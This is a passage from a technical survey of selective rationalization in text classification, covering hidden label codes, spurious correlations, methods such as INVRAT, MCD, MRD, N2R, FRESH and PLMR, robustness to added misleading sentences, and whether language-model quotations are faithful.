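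The developer can also train a small classifier on the mask alone, replacing every selected token with the same placeholder and every other token with a blank. With two balanced labels, accuracy well above 50% means that the number or position of the selected words reveals the label. This test would detect the first-token code and GenSPP's empty rationales. High accuracy can also have a harmless cause, such as disappointed reviewers writing longer complaints, so the developer should read some examples before concluding that the selector is at fault.

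The mask alone may not reveal a code made of full stops and commas, because their positions vary from text to text. To find such a code, the developer can list the tokens that the selector keeps most often. For each token, the developer can then compare the share of positive labels among all texts containing it with the share among texts where the selector kept it. A jump from 50% to 99% for a punctuation mark is a clear sign of a code. A smaller jump for a word like "gorgeous" may only mean that the selector uses context.

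Holvoet's test of giving the rationales to a separate full-text classifier is useful here too, and a predictor trained on random masks, like EVAL-X, can replace that classifier. The new predictor should not be trained on the rationales themselves. Jethani and colleagues point out that ROAR, a well-known evaluation method, can give a degenerate system a good score because it retrains a classifier on masked inputs, and that classifier can learn the code.

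Finally, the developer can freeze the predictor and train a new attacker against it, with the same selection rate as the original selector. A system built with A2I also needs a new attacker, because its predictor has already adapted to the one used in training. If the new attacker often succeeds, the developer should look at the words it selected. If it gets negative reviews classified as positive by selecting full stops, the predictor has learned to treat full stops as a code for the positive label. The predictor has confused smell with appearance if selecting "smells stale" makes it rate a good-looking beer's appearance as negative.

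## When the data reward the wrong words

A selector and predictor can avoid both interlocking and hidden codes and still choose the wrong words. Training favors the words that best predict the label, which may not be the reason for it. For example, the ratings of a beer's different aspects are correlated, so "smells wonderful" helps predict the appearance label, even in reviews the system has never seen. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. Unlike a hidden code, it exists in the data before the selector chooses any words.

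Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, use a small model to show how the link arises. Half of all beers come from a good brand. Comments on looks and on taste are each favourable 90% of the time for a good brand and 10% of the time otherwise. The appearance label depends only on the looks comment and agrees with it 90% of the time. After a favourable taste comment, the probability of a favourable looks comment is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the probability of a positive appearance label is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. The taste comment therefore predicts the label correctly about three-quarters of the time, although it does not influence the label.

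The looks comment is still the better predictor in this model. Liu and colleagues argue that this is usual, because the link between taste and label runs through the looks. But that argument compares whole comments, and a single phrase about the looks can be less informative than a phrase about something else. Here are invented counts for 1,000 reviews, half of them with a positive appearance label:

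| Content of the review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Mutual information with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gorgeous amber" | 180 | 20 | 0.090 |
| "smells wonderful" | 370 | 130 | 0.120 |
| any praise of the looks | 450 | 50 | 0.368 |

"Gorgeous amber" is the more reliable phrase when it appears, since 90% of the reviews containing it are positive. But 800 reviews lack it, and 40% of those are positive, so the average uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.325 + 0.8 × 0.673 = 0.603, only 0.090 below the initial 0.693. "Smells wonderful" reduces the uncertainty further, to 0.573. A selector that recognized every way of praising a beer's looks would do best by choosing the looks, but one that has learned only a few common phrases gets a lower loss by choosing the smell, and the predictor then adapts to that choice.

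### Removing the correlation or using its changes

One remedy is to filter the training reviews, as Lei and colleagues did to weaken the correlation. Filtering discards data, requires a rating for each aspect that might mislead the selector, and does nothing about influences that nobody recorded.

In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang and colleagues leave the spurious correlation in the training data and use its variation to find the real evidence. They divide the data into environments, which are groups of texts that differ in how often features occur, such as reviews of different brands. They assume that the real evidence has the same relationship to the label in every environment.

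In their example, a reviewer's smell comment, palate comment and overall verdict each predict a beer's smell rating with a probability of 0.9. The smell comment influences the rating, the rating influences the verdict, and the palate comment is merely correlated with the other two. In a second environment, where 60% of smell comments are favourable instead of 50%, the probability of a good smell rating is still 0.9 after a favourable smell comment, but rises to 0.926 after a favourable verdict and 0.912 after a favourable palate comment.

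Their system, INVRAT, trains two predictors on the same rationale, and one of them also receives the name of the environment. If L is the loss of the ordinary predictor and L_e the loss of the informed one, the selector can minimize

L + λ max(0, L − L_e),

plus the usual limits on length and gaps. Knowing the environment should not help when the rationale is the real evidence, so the second term penalizes words whose meaning changes between environments.

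For a test on film reviews, Chang and colleagues put a comma or full stop before each sentence. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% in the test reviews. The basic model highlighted the marks in 78.2% of test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. INVRAT never highlighted them and was 87.1% accurate.

They also trained on beer reviews with strongly correlated ratings, using the strength of the correlation to form two environments. With 20 words selected, INVRAT raised F1 from 12.3 to 53.5 on appearance and from 21.6 to 48.0 on palate. Validation accuracy rose by less than four points on each.

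The method can only detect a spurious correlation that varies between the available environments. Chang and colleagues formed the beer environments from the ratings of the other aspects, which Lei and colleagues also needed for filtering. A developer with such ratings can also check a predictor by measuring its accuracy on reviews where the aspects disagree. If the appearance predictor fails mostly on good-looking beers that smell bad, it is probably using the words about smell.

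### Scoring words and finding shortcuts

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, need only one environment. They score a selected word by how much the probability of the correct label y falls when the selector drops that word and keeps the others:

score = max(0, p(y | rationale) − p(y | rationale without the word)).

If "gorgeous amber" gives 0.9 and "amber" alone gives 0.6, the score of "gorgeous" is 0.3. Under three assumptions, the difference is the probability that keeping the word is both necessary and sufficient for the label, given the other choices:

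- Consistency: the label observed with a selection is the label that would result from imposing that selection.
- Ignorability: the text contains everything that could influence both the selection and the label.
- Monotonicity: changing a correct choice about a word never turns a wrong label into the right one.

Monotonicity often fails during training, and the score is then only a lower bound on that probability. The system subtracts μ times the average of ln(1 + score) from the loss. Computing each score takes another run of the predictor, so the system scores only a random sample of the selected words.

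With BERT and 10% of the tokens selected, this raised F1 on beer aroma to 39.0, compared with 30.1 for the best of five other methods. The gains on appearance and palate were only about one point. When a comma or full stop was inserted into the data to match the label 80% of the time, the system selected 37.9% of the inserted marks on aroma and 3.0% on palate, while the basic model selected 97.4% and 55.7%.

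The scores come from the trained predictor, so a high score shows only that the predictor depends on a word, which may not be the reason for the label. For example, if the predictor has learned that "smells wonderful" raises the probability of a good appearance from 0.5 to 0.8, that phrase also scores 0.3.

In *Towards Faithful Explanations*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) use human marks on part of the training data to identify the wrong words. They first train an ordinary selector without the marks and then run it on the marked texts. If the selector keeps a run of three or more tokens that people did not mark, that run counts as a shortcut. In one negative film review, the shortcut was a passage saying the film "received a lukewarm response" on review sites. The passage predicts a negative review, but it reports other critics' opinions, which are not this reviewer's reason for disliking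 the film.

One version of their system then trains the predictor to give every label the same probability when given only a shortcut. Because the predictor uses the same parameters for all texts, it should also ignore similar passages in unmarked texts. Yue and colleagues report that, on five datasets, their system produced better predictions and rationales than methods that used no marks or equally few. The method assumes that people marked all the evidence. If they stopped after finding enough to justify the label, the system will treat the remaining evidence as a shortcut.

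### Conditional independence as the criterion

Two methods from Liu's group replace the mutual-information objective instead of correcting it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, start from a property of the small brand model. Once the looks comment is known, the taste comment gives no further information about the appearance label. In a causal diagram, the looks comment blocks every path between the taste comment and the label, a condition called d-separation. Liu and colleagues prove that if the label does not influence the text, the rationale d-separates its complement from the label exactly when the rationale contains all of the label's direct causes.

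Their criterion, minimum conditional dependence (MCD), therefore looks for a rationale that predicts the label just as the full text does:

minimize KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | z)).

In training, one predictor learns the labels from both full texts and rationales. The program then freezes the predictor and adjusts the selector to bring the predictions from the rationale and the full text closer together.

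The method from 2024, maximizing the remaining discrepancy (MRD), looks at the complement z̄ instead:

maximize KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | z̄)).

Removing an irrelevant sentence or the taste comment leaves the prediction unchanged as long as the looks comment remains. Liu and colleagues conclude that MRD treats spurious features as plain noise, so a selector that starts on noise has no reason to move towards them. Both criteria can be calculated exactly for the brand model:

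| Words selected | Mutual information (maximize) | MCD divergence (minimize) | MRD discrepancy (maximize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks comment | 0.368 | 0 | 0.231 |
| taste comment | 0.138 | 0.231 | 0 |
| irrelevant words | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| looks and taste comments | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |

In every row, the mutual information and the MCD divergence add up to 0.368, apart from rounding. The sum is always I(Y; X), because the rationale Z is part of the text X and the average divergence therefore equals I(Y; X) − I(Y; Z). The selector cannot change I(Y; X), so with exact probabilities, minimizing the MCD divergence is the same as maximizing mutual information. MCD's advantage in experiments must come from how training approximates those probabilities, probably because the predictor also learns from full texts.

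MRD is a different objective, but the last row shows a limit to the claim about noise. Once the selector has the looks comment, adding the taste comment raises the discrepancy from 0.231 to 0.368, while adding irrelevant words leaves it unchanged. If the selection rate allows more words than the looks comment contains, the selector scores higher under MRD by adding spurious evidence. MRD also never trains its predictor on the rationale alone, so a developer who wants predictions from only the selected words has to train another predictor.

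These are the F1 scores on beer reviews that nobody had filtered to reduce the correlation, with about 10% of the tokens selected:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, as listed in the MCD paper | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Basic model, as listed in the MRD paper | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| FR | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
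| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

How the basic model compares with other methods depends heavily on which of its two rows is used. On appearance, MCD leads it by 40 points in the first row and by 4 in the second. The second row also puts the basic model ahead of INVRAT on all three aspects. The basic model's aroma score varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.7. MRD's clearest gain over MCD is 10.4 points, on palate. With about 30% of the tokens selected, MRD leads MCD by less than one point on all three aspects.

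MCD also performed well with the planted first-token code. At the hardest level, its F1 on palate was 63.1, about 12 points higher than FR's. Whatever the reason, this makes MCD a good choice when a developer suspects both a code and a spurious correlation.

### Why the rest of a rationale adds so little

Even without spurious features, a selector may stop after finding part of the evidence. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues trace this to mutual information itself. Suppose a complete rationale has two parts, R₁ and R₂. The chain rule gives

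I(Y; R₁, R₂) = I(Y; R₁) + I(Y; R₂ | R₁).

The last term is the information gained from finding the second part after the first. If it is smaller than I(Y; R₂), the second part adds less than it would provide alone. For example, suppose each part agrees with a balanced label 90% of the time, with independent errors. Either part alone provides 0.368 nats of information about the label. The two parts agree with each other in 82% of reviews, where they make one label 98.8% likely. In the other 18% they disagree, which leaves both labels equally likely. Together they provide 0.514 nats, so the second part adds only 0.146.

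This always happens when the parts are independent of each other within each class, but it can fail otherwise. If neither "not" nor "good" predicts the label alone but the two together determine it, the second word provides all the information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality can hold in either direction. They add that the predictor's final step, which turns scores into probabilities, flattens out once the prediction is confident and weakens the gradient further.

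Their alternative, N2R (norm to rationale), measures how strongly the predictor's encoder responds to the selected words. The encoder turns the rationale into a vector Enc(z), and the selector minimizes

−ln ‖Enc(z)‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is the length of the vector. The predictor still trains with cross-entropy. The idea is that a trained layer responds to a limited set of directions. In high dimensions, an unfamiliar input is nearly at right angles to all of them, so the output is close to zero. Familiar content lines up with some of them and produces a longer vector.

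In a layer with weight matrix W, each output is a weighted sum over the dimensions of the input x. If k dimensions contain useful information and contribute equally, and the noise in the rest cancels out, then ‖xW‖₂ is proportional to k. Going from 80% to 100% useful content then lengthens the output vector as much as going from 20% to 40%. Liu and colleagues admit that the useful dimensions may not contribute equally in practice. When they measured a trained predictor, the length grew even faster than this as they restored the human-marked words.

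The logarithm restores some of the diminishing returns. If the length is proportional to k, raising k from 20% to 40% lowers the loss by 0.69, but raising it from 80% to 100% lowers the loss by only 0.22.

| Rationale F1, about 15% selected | Basic model | N2R | N2R with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
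| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combination did best on all four datasets. Cross-entropy gives a stronger signal early in training, when the selector has found little of the evidence, and the vector length gives a stronger one later.

N2R addresses incomplete rationales more directly than spurious ones. A predictor that has learned to use "smells wonderful" will respond strongly to that phrase, and this experiment used the filtered beer reviews. There is some evidence that N2R also helps with spurious rationales. On a task of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, it raised F1 from 35.0 to 49.1. In the published example, the basic model selected mostly water, while N2R selected the whole bird.

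### Assumptions that the data cannot settle

The papers differ on what causes what in the same beer reviews. In Chang and colleagues' diagram, the smell rating influences the overall verdict. MCD assumes that a label never influences the text, because annotators label texts that already exist. But on BeerAdvocate, the person who wrote the review also gave the ratings. If Chang and colleagues are right, a favourable smell comment and a favourable verdict together make a good smell rating 98.8% likely, compared with 90% for the smell comment alone. The verdict then adds information about the smell rating, so MCD would keep it.

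Data from one environment cannot show which of these accounts is correct. In the example from Chang and colleagues, the smell comment and the verdict can be swapped without changing any joint probability with the rating, although one is a cause of the rating and the other an effect. A second environment distinguishes the two only if the developer is right about which relationship stays constant. Developers can check whether it does across the environments they have, but not across future ones.

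Ignorability is just as hard to verify, because a dataset contains no record of unmeasured influences. With shortcut discovery, a person can read the passages and judge whether they are evidence, but cannot determine this from the labels alone. So a developer should choose a method based on how the labels were produced, and should not treat a high F1 on beer reviews as confirmation of the method's causal assumptions.

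### Misleading text added to the input

A selector that has learned to ignore irrelevant passages might also protect the predictor from text that someone adds to mislead it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, using BERT-based systems on five datasets. They added one sentence to the beginning or end of each test text without changing the correct label. The addition was a string of random words, a sentence from Wikipedia, or a sentence written to mislead, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer's appearance. None of the systems was trained on texts with such additions.

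Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points. The misleading sentences had much larger effects. The table gives scores before and after adding them for a full-text classifier, the information-bottleneck method of Paranjape and colleagues, and SPECTRA. The scores are accuracy, except for SQuAD, where they are answer F1.

| Dataset | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
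|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (reading questions) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (finding answers) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |

The attack lowered the selective systems' scores less than the full-text model's on four of the five datasets. On SQuAD, though, the full-text model still had the highest score after the attack because it started much higher. Selecting words gave a large advantage in the final score only on the beer appearance dataset.

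On the hotel reviews, selection made things worse. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence saying that a car was dirty or clean, the bottleneck selector included the adjective in its rationale 98.5% of the time, compared with half the time when the adjective was "old" or "new". On the beer reviews, it picked "horrible" or "fabulous" from an added sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The hotel selector had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described, and a short rationale contained few other words to outweigh them.

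On SQuAD, a misleading sentence lowered the bottleneck system's score from 77.1 to 72.1 when added at the end, and to 40.9 when added at the beginning. Training the selector on human marks did not help. On FEVER, it increased the drop in score from 5.2 to 8.8 points, and on MultiRC, the selector picked the added sentence 58.7% of the time instead of 35.8%.

A simple change to training worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalized the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, misleading sentences then lowered the bottleneck system's score by only 0.6 points, even though the sentences inserted in training were unrelated to the claims. The method requires no human marks and no knowledge of the attack.

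A system's rationale can change, however, even when its prediction does not. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes a search for trigger words that cause this. Under the attack, existing systems often selected meaningless tokens or spurious evidence instead, and the damage was generally greater for the rationales of BERT-based systems. Training on attacked texts from a film-review dataset and MultiRC, a standard way to make predictions more robust, did not make the rationales significantly more stable. Developers who expect hostile input should therefore compare the highlighted words before and after an attack, even if accuracy does not drop.

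## Training in stages, with human marks or with pretrained models

Most of the methods described so far train a selector and a predictor together from labels alone, so the selector has to find the evidence while the predictor is still learning to use it. Developers can instead train the two networks one after the other. They can also train the selector on examples of evidence marked by people, or build both networks from a pretrained language model.

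### FRESH: score, cut and retrain

Jain and colleagues call their staged method FRESH, short for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier c on the full texts, then score every word in each text with a post hoc method.
2. Cut each text down to its k highest-scoring words, or to the unbroken passage of k words with the highest total score.
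3. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on the cut texts alone.

In the beer review, with k = 2, the two highest-scoring words might be "gorgeous" and "stale", while the best pair of adjacent words might be "gorgeous amber". The developer can also train a separate selector to imitate these selections, but this did not improve the results on its own.

Jain and colleagues tried gradients and attention weights as scores, with BERT as the classifier. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, with the lowest and highest of five runs in brackets. The joint method is Lei and colleagues' method, rebuilt with BERT.

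| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 90 | 74 (47–84) | 81 (80–82) |
| News topics | 20% | 94 | 92 (90–92) | 91 (90–91) |
| Medical trial abstracts | 10% | 73 | 53 (45–56) | 68 (59–73) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 95 | 87 (80–91) | 94 (93–95) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 68 | 64 (61–65) | 67 (66–67) |

FRESH is usually more accurate, varies less between runs and has no penalty weights to tune. But the comparison favours it somewhat, because its column shows the best of four versions and the joint column shows the better of two. The jointly trained selectors also tended to keep every word or none. Jain and colleagues therefore cut those rationales to the set length at test time, although the predictor had not been trained on rationales of that length.

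People also judged 100 texts per dataset from the selected passages alone. On film reviews, they got 92% right with FRESH's unbroken passages and 84% with random passages of the same length. On MultiRC, FRESH's passages helped people little more than random ones, although the predictor that used them nearly matched the full-text classifier. People got 69% right with FRESH's passages, 65% with random passages and 87% with human-marked evidence.

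### What FRESH guarantees

The predictor in FRESH receives only the words in the cut, and in that sense the cut is faithful to the predictor. This holds even if the scores are not faithful to anything. Attention weights may poorly explain how c made its own prediction, but c's prediction is not the system's output.

As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee does not cover why c gave those words high scores. If c partly uses words about smell to predict the rating for a beer's appearance, the predictor may learn from those words too. The scores may also be higher for words that fit the label c has already predicted, which would make c a dominant selector.

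Interlocking can't occur, because c never adapts to the predictor. c also isn't rewarded for developing a code, because its training ends before the predictor's begins. But the predictor can still learn any accidental pattern in the cuts, so it is still worth checking for codes.

### Training the selector on human marks

If people have marked the evidence in some training texts, the selector can learn from the marks directly. Let hᵢ be 1 if people marked token i and 0 if they did not, and let sᵢ be the selector's value for that token, between 0 and 1. Carton and colleagues replace the length penalty with a second cross-entropy:

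loss = prediction loss + (μ/n) Σ wᵢ [−hᵢ ln sᵢ − (1 − hᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)].

The weight μ balances the two goals. In the plain version, every wᵢ is 1. A larger wᵢ for marked tokens penalizes the model more for missing evidence than for adding irrelevant words.

Suppose people marked "gorgeous amber", and the selector gives "gorgeous" a probability of 0.8, "amber" 0.3 and each of the other eight words 0.1. The unweighted average loss is (0.223 + 1.204 + 8 × 0.105)/10, or about 0.227, and "amber" accounts for 53% of it. Giving marked words a weight of 5 raises the average to 0.798 and the share from "amber" to 75%.

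Carton and colleagues favoured recall because removing words from the human-marked evidence reduced accuracy much more than adding the same number of irrelevant words. On MultiRC, giving the marked sentences to a BERT classifier trained on full texts raised its accuracy from 68% to 74%, and the gain lasted until they had randomly removed about 40% of the marked words.

The next table gives label accuracy, followed by rationale F1 where the system selects words.

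| Dataset | Full-text BERT | Labels only | Labels and marks, plain | Best variant with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 / 22.2 | 67.0 / 46.5 | 71.2 / 57.1 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 / 22.6 | 90.7 / 68.4 | 91.5 / 81.2 |
| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 / 40.6 | 87.8 / 58.7 | 90.1 / 59.6 |

Training with human marks reliably made the rationales more like people's, but the plain loss did little to improve accuracy and lowered it on E-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The best variants were more accurate, but Carton and colleagues chose them from 72 combinations of settings (36 for E-SNLI), and the small gain on E-SNLI was not statistically significant.

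These variants also lose the main guarantee of selective rationalization, that the predictor sees only the selected words. They add one vector to the selected tokens and another to the rest, so the predictor reads the full text with the important parts tagged. A developer who needs to certify that the predictor didn't use the unselected words can't use these variants.

Testing a full-text classifier on only the marked evidence is an easy way to estimate whether training with the marks will improve accuracy. The classifier's accuracy rose on MultiRC, barely changed on FEVER and dropped from 89.7% to 73.9% on E-SNLI. The gains from training with the marks followed the same order, largest on MultiRC and smallest on E-SNLI. Training a classifier on the marked evidence is a less informative test. On E-SNLI, this reached almost 100% accuracy, probably because the annotators had different instructions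 for each label, so the marks revealed the label.

Even good marks can mislead a classifier. On MultiRC, 26% of the human rationales led the full-text classifier to a wrong answer. Carton and colleagues tried ignoring these rationales in training, but accuracy either stayed the same or fell, possibly because there were fewer examples to learn from.

There is no general rule for how many marks a developer needs. Jain and colleagues compared training with marks on 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the texts. Marks improved FRESH's predictions slightly on the medical abstracts and not at all on MultiRC. They improved joint training considerably on the abstracts, although its results still varied between runs. In the 2007 film-review experiment, marks on half of the reviews produced most of the gain. It therefore makes sense to mark a few hundred texts, measure the effect on accuracy and rationale F1,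 and mark more only if the effect is still growing.

### Finding evidence of overdoses in death reports

When nobody has marked the evidence, language models can mark it approximately. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. Confirming an overdose death in the United States often takes months, but investigators' reports from the scene are available within days. The dataset contained 9,263 reports from one jurisdiction, labeled by whether the death was an overdose.

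Experts listed features that suggest an overdose, such as injection equipment at the scene. Three large language models then judged whether each sentence was evidence for each feature, and the majority decided. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.361. A much smaller model, pretrained on medical text, learned to find the sentences that the majority had chosen. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a language model with about eight billion parameters to label the death, using three different inputs:

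| Input to the final classifier | Llama-3.1: macro-F1 | Qwen3: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| whole report | 81.1 | 76.6 |
| evidence sentences only | 77.8 | 76.5 |
| report and evidence sentences | 82.9 | 83.1 |

A rule-based system already in use, which relies on features recorded by experts, scored 72.1 on the same test reports. Gupta and colleagues recommend the version with both inputs, but it is not strictly selective, because its classifier can use any sentence in the report. The strictly selective version still scored higher than the rule-based system. With Qwen3, it did almost as well as a classifier given the whole report. It scored about five points below the best version with Llama-3.1 and nearly seven below it with Qwen3.

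The wording of the evidence mattered too. A simple classifier that received only a yes or no for each feature scored 62.1. In one report, the phrase "remote h/o drug use" triggered the feature for a history of drug use, but another extracted sentence showed that the drug was marijuana, which the experts did not count. The system correctly labelled the death as not an overdose.

Two errors show why it helps to separate extraction from prediction. The first happened in the classifier, which gave too much weight to the family's statement that the person did not use drugs, even though the system had extracted mentions of a cut straw, a loose pill and powder. The second began with the choice of sentences, which reported only that investigators had found no drugs and that the family knew of no drug use.

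Expert feedback raised the F1 for finding evidence sentences from 60.2 to 68.4, and from 26 to 52 for benzodiazepines. Experts can also correct the extracted sentences before they go to the classifier. But if the classifier also receives the whole report, a misleading sentence deleted from the evidence is still in the classifier's input.

### Why BERT often selects worse words

The basic method selects worse words with BERT than with small recurrent networks, and so do some later methods. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues collected results for systems that keep about 10% of the tokens:

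| Rationale F1 on beer reviews | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, small recurrent networks | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| Basic model, BERT | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| A2R, BERT | 25.9 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' word scores, BERT | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 |
| FR, BERT | 26.4 | 34.8 | 30.9 |
| FR with A2I, BERT | 33.6 | 40.5 | 33.3 |

The first two rows are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues ran the recurrent networks themselves, with a penalty for gaps. They left that penalty out of their BERT experiments to match Zhang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the numbers for the basic model, A2R and the word scores. Human marks are mostly unbroken passages, so leaving out the penalty could by itself lower F1.

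The copied scores also don't follow the usual F1 formula. For Zhang and colleagues' method on aroma, the listed precision of 60.3 and recall of 35.4 give an F1 of 44.6, but the listed F1 is 39.0. The higher score would put the method ahead of FR with A2I, whose 40.5 does fit the formula.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* cites the same source for its BERT results but lists scores for the basic model that are four to seven points higher. It also compares encoders on aroma, reporting an F1 of 41.8 for a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 for a three-layer one and 32.0 for BERT. Both papers find that BERT selects worse words, but they differ on how much worse.

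The same paper counts how often the basic BERT model predicts correctly from meaningless words. In 47.7% of the aroma test reviews, the model predicted the right label even though it selected at most 20% of the marked words and at least 30% of its selection was punctuation or function words, such as articles and prepositions. This happened much less often with recurrent networks.

The proposed explanation is that BERT makes the words in a text too similar to each other. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every token's vector. After 12 layers, the vectors for "gorgeous" and "is" may be so alike that the selector can't easily keep one and drop the other. To measure this, the researchers computed the spread of the vectors h₁, …, hₙ around their average h̄:

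T = (1/(n − 1)) Σ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖².

Two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a spread of 1. If mixing turns them into (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), the spread falls to 0.01. In BERT and two related models, the spread was much smaller after the last layer than after the middle ones. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the spread also shrinks if all the vectors become shorter without becoming more alike.

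### Selecting halfway through the network

The PLMR method selects words before their vectors become too similar. It uses seven of BERT's 12 layers for the selector and the other five for the predictor. Two of the selector's layers discard tokens in stages, so irrelevant words stop influencing the others before the selector makes its final choice.

The predictor trains on both the rationale and the full text. An extra loss term grows with the difference between the predictor's loss on the rationale and on the full text. This pushes the selector to find words that work at least as well as the full text. After training, the predictor is meant to receive only the rationale.

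| BERT, 10% selected: rationale F1 | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues' word scores | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR without full-text training | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the gain remains without the full-text training, so it probably comes from how PLMR selects words. Larger models brought no clear benefit. With about 20% of the tokens selected on appearance, PLMR scored 89.0 with BERT-base and 88.3 with BERT-large.

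The experimental settings matter almost as much as the methods. PLMR's F1 on appearance was 56.8 in one comparison and 70.0 in another in the same paper, both with about 10% of the text selected. This 13-point gap for one method is a good reason not to rank BERT systems by numbers from different tables.

A developer should also check what PLMR's predictor receives. The published formula multiplies the original words by the mask, but the predictor consists of BERT's later layers, which normally read vectors from the earlier layers. Those vectors already contain information about dropped words. The developer can test whether this information affects the output by fixing the mask, replacing a dropped word and running the system again. If the output changes, the dropped word still influences the prediction, and the system lacks certification of exclusion.

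### Learning from a larger selector

Small models have a different problem, because they often lose more accuracy than large ones when they have to select words. REKD, the method that Dai and Goebel introduced in 2026, uses a larger selective system as a teacher. The developer first trains the teacher, then trains a smaller student on

α × (usual loss) + (1 − α) × [0.5 × mask difference + τ² × label difference].

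The mask difference is the KL divergence from the teacher's selection values to the student's, summed over all tokens. If the teacher gives "gorgeous" 0.9, the word adds 0.226 when the student gives it 0.6, but only 0.011 when the student gives it 0.85. The label difference compares their predictions in the same way. Both use the Gumbel-softmax temperature τ, so the student learns from the teacher's softer outputs first and its sharper ones later. The factor τ² compensates for the weaker label gradients at high temperatures.

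With about 10% of the tokens selected on film reviews, REKD raised the accuracy of a small BERT from 88.1% to 90.6%, and that of an even smaller one from 86.3% to 89.2%. Both models trained with REKD were more than a percentage point more accurate than the same models trained on full texts. But the full-text models had no teacher, so this doesn't show that reading fewer words is better.

The gains were larger on images, where small models had lost more accuracy. With about 15% of each image selected, the smallest model's accuracy on a ten-class task rose from 79.7% to 93.6%.

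Dai and Goebel again measured only accuracy, but they argue that the teacher's guidance makes it harder for a student to develop a code. That is true only if the teacher has no code of its own, because the mask difference rewards the student for copying whatever the teacher selects. The developer should therefore check the teacher for codes before training any students.

### Asking a language model for the evidence

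A large language model can label a text and quote its evidence without a selector. Liu and colleagues compared their small recurrent systems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They tested it with two worked examples in the prompt and also after fine-tuning on the labels. The scores are rationale F1:

| System | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
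|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 51.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| Basic model with A2I, about 10% selected | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |

The results are mixed, and the comparison is uneven because Llama could quote any amount of text. On beer appearance, the fine-tuned model found about the same share of the marked words as the small system, with higher precision (86.3% against 78.3%). It is surprising that fine-tuning helped so much on the beer reviews, since the labels don't indicate which words to quote.

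The model did not always follow the required format. On two hotel datasets, about half of the fine-tuned model's answers contained no clear label, so Liu and colleagues did not report its accuracy. When given two examples, the model sometimes wrote a commentary instead of a quotation. Results from an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

The overdose study offers more recent evidence on language models as selectors, though it doesn't compare them with jointly trained selectors. The moderate agreement between its three models shows that the choice of model can change which sentences are selected as evidence.

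### A quotation is not the same as an input

Even a perfect quotation doesn't show which words the model used. Suppose a language model is given the beer review and outputs the label "positive" and the quotation "gorgeous amber". The model had access to all ten words, so the label might have depended on "pour", or might stay the same without the quoted words.

An explanation can still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer in its own words. Other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, both with and without the explanation. The score is

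(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

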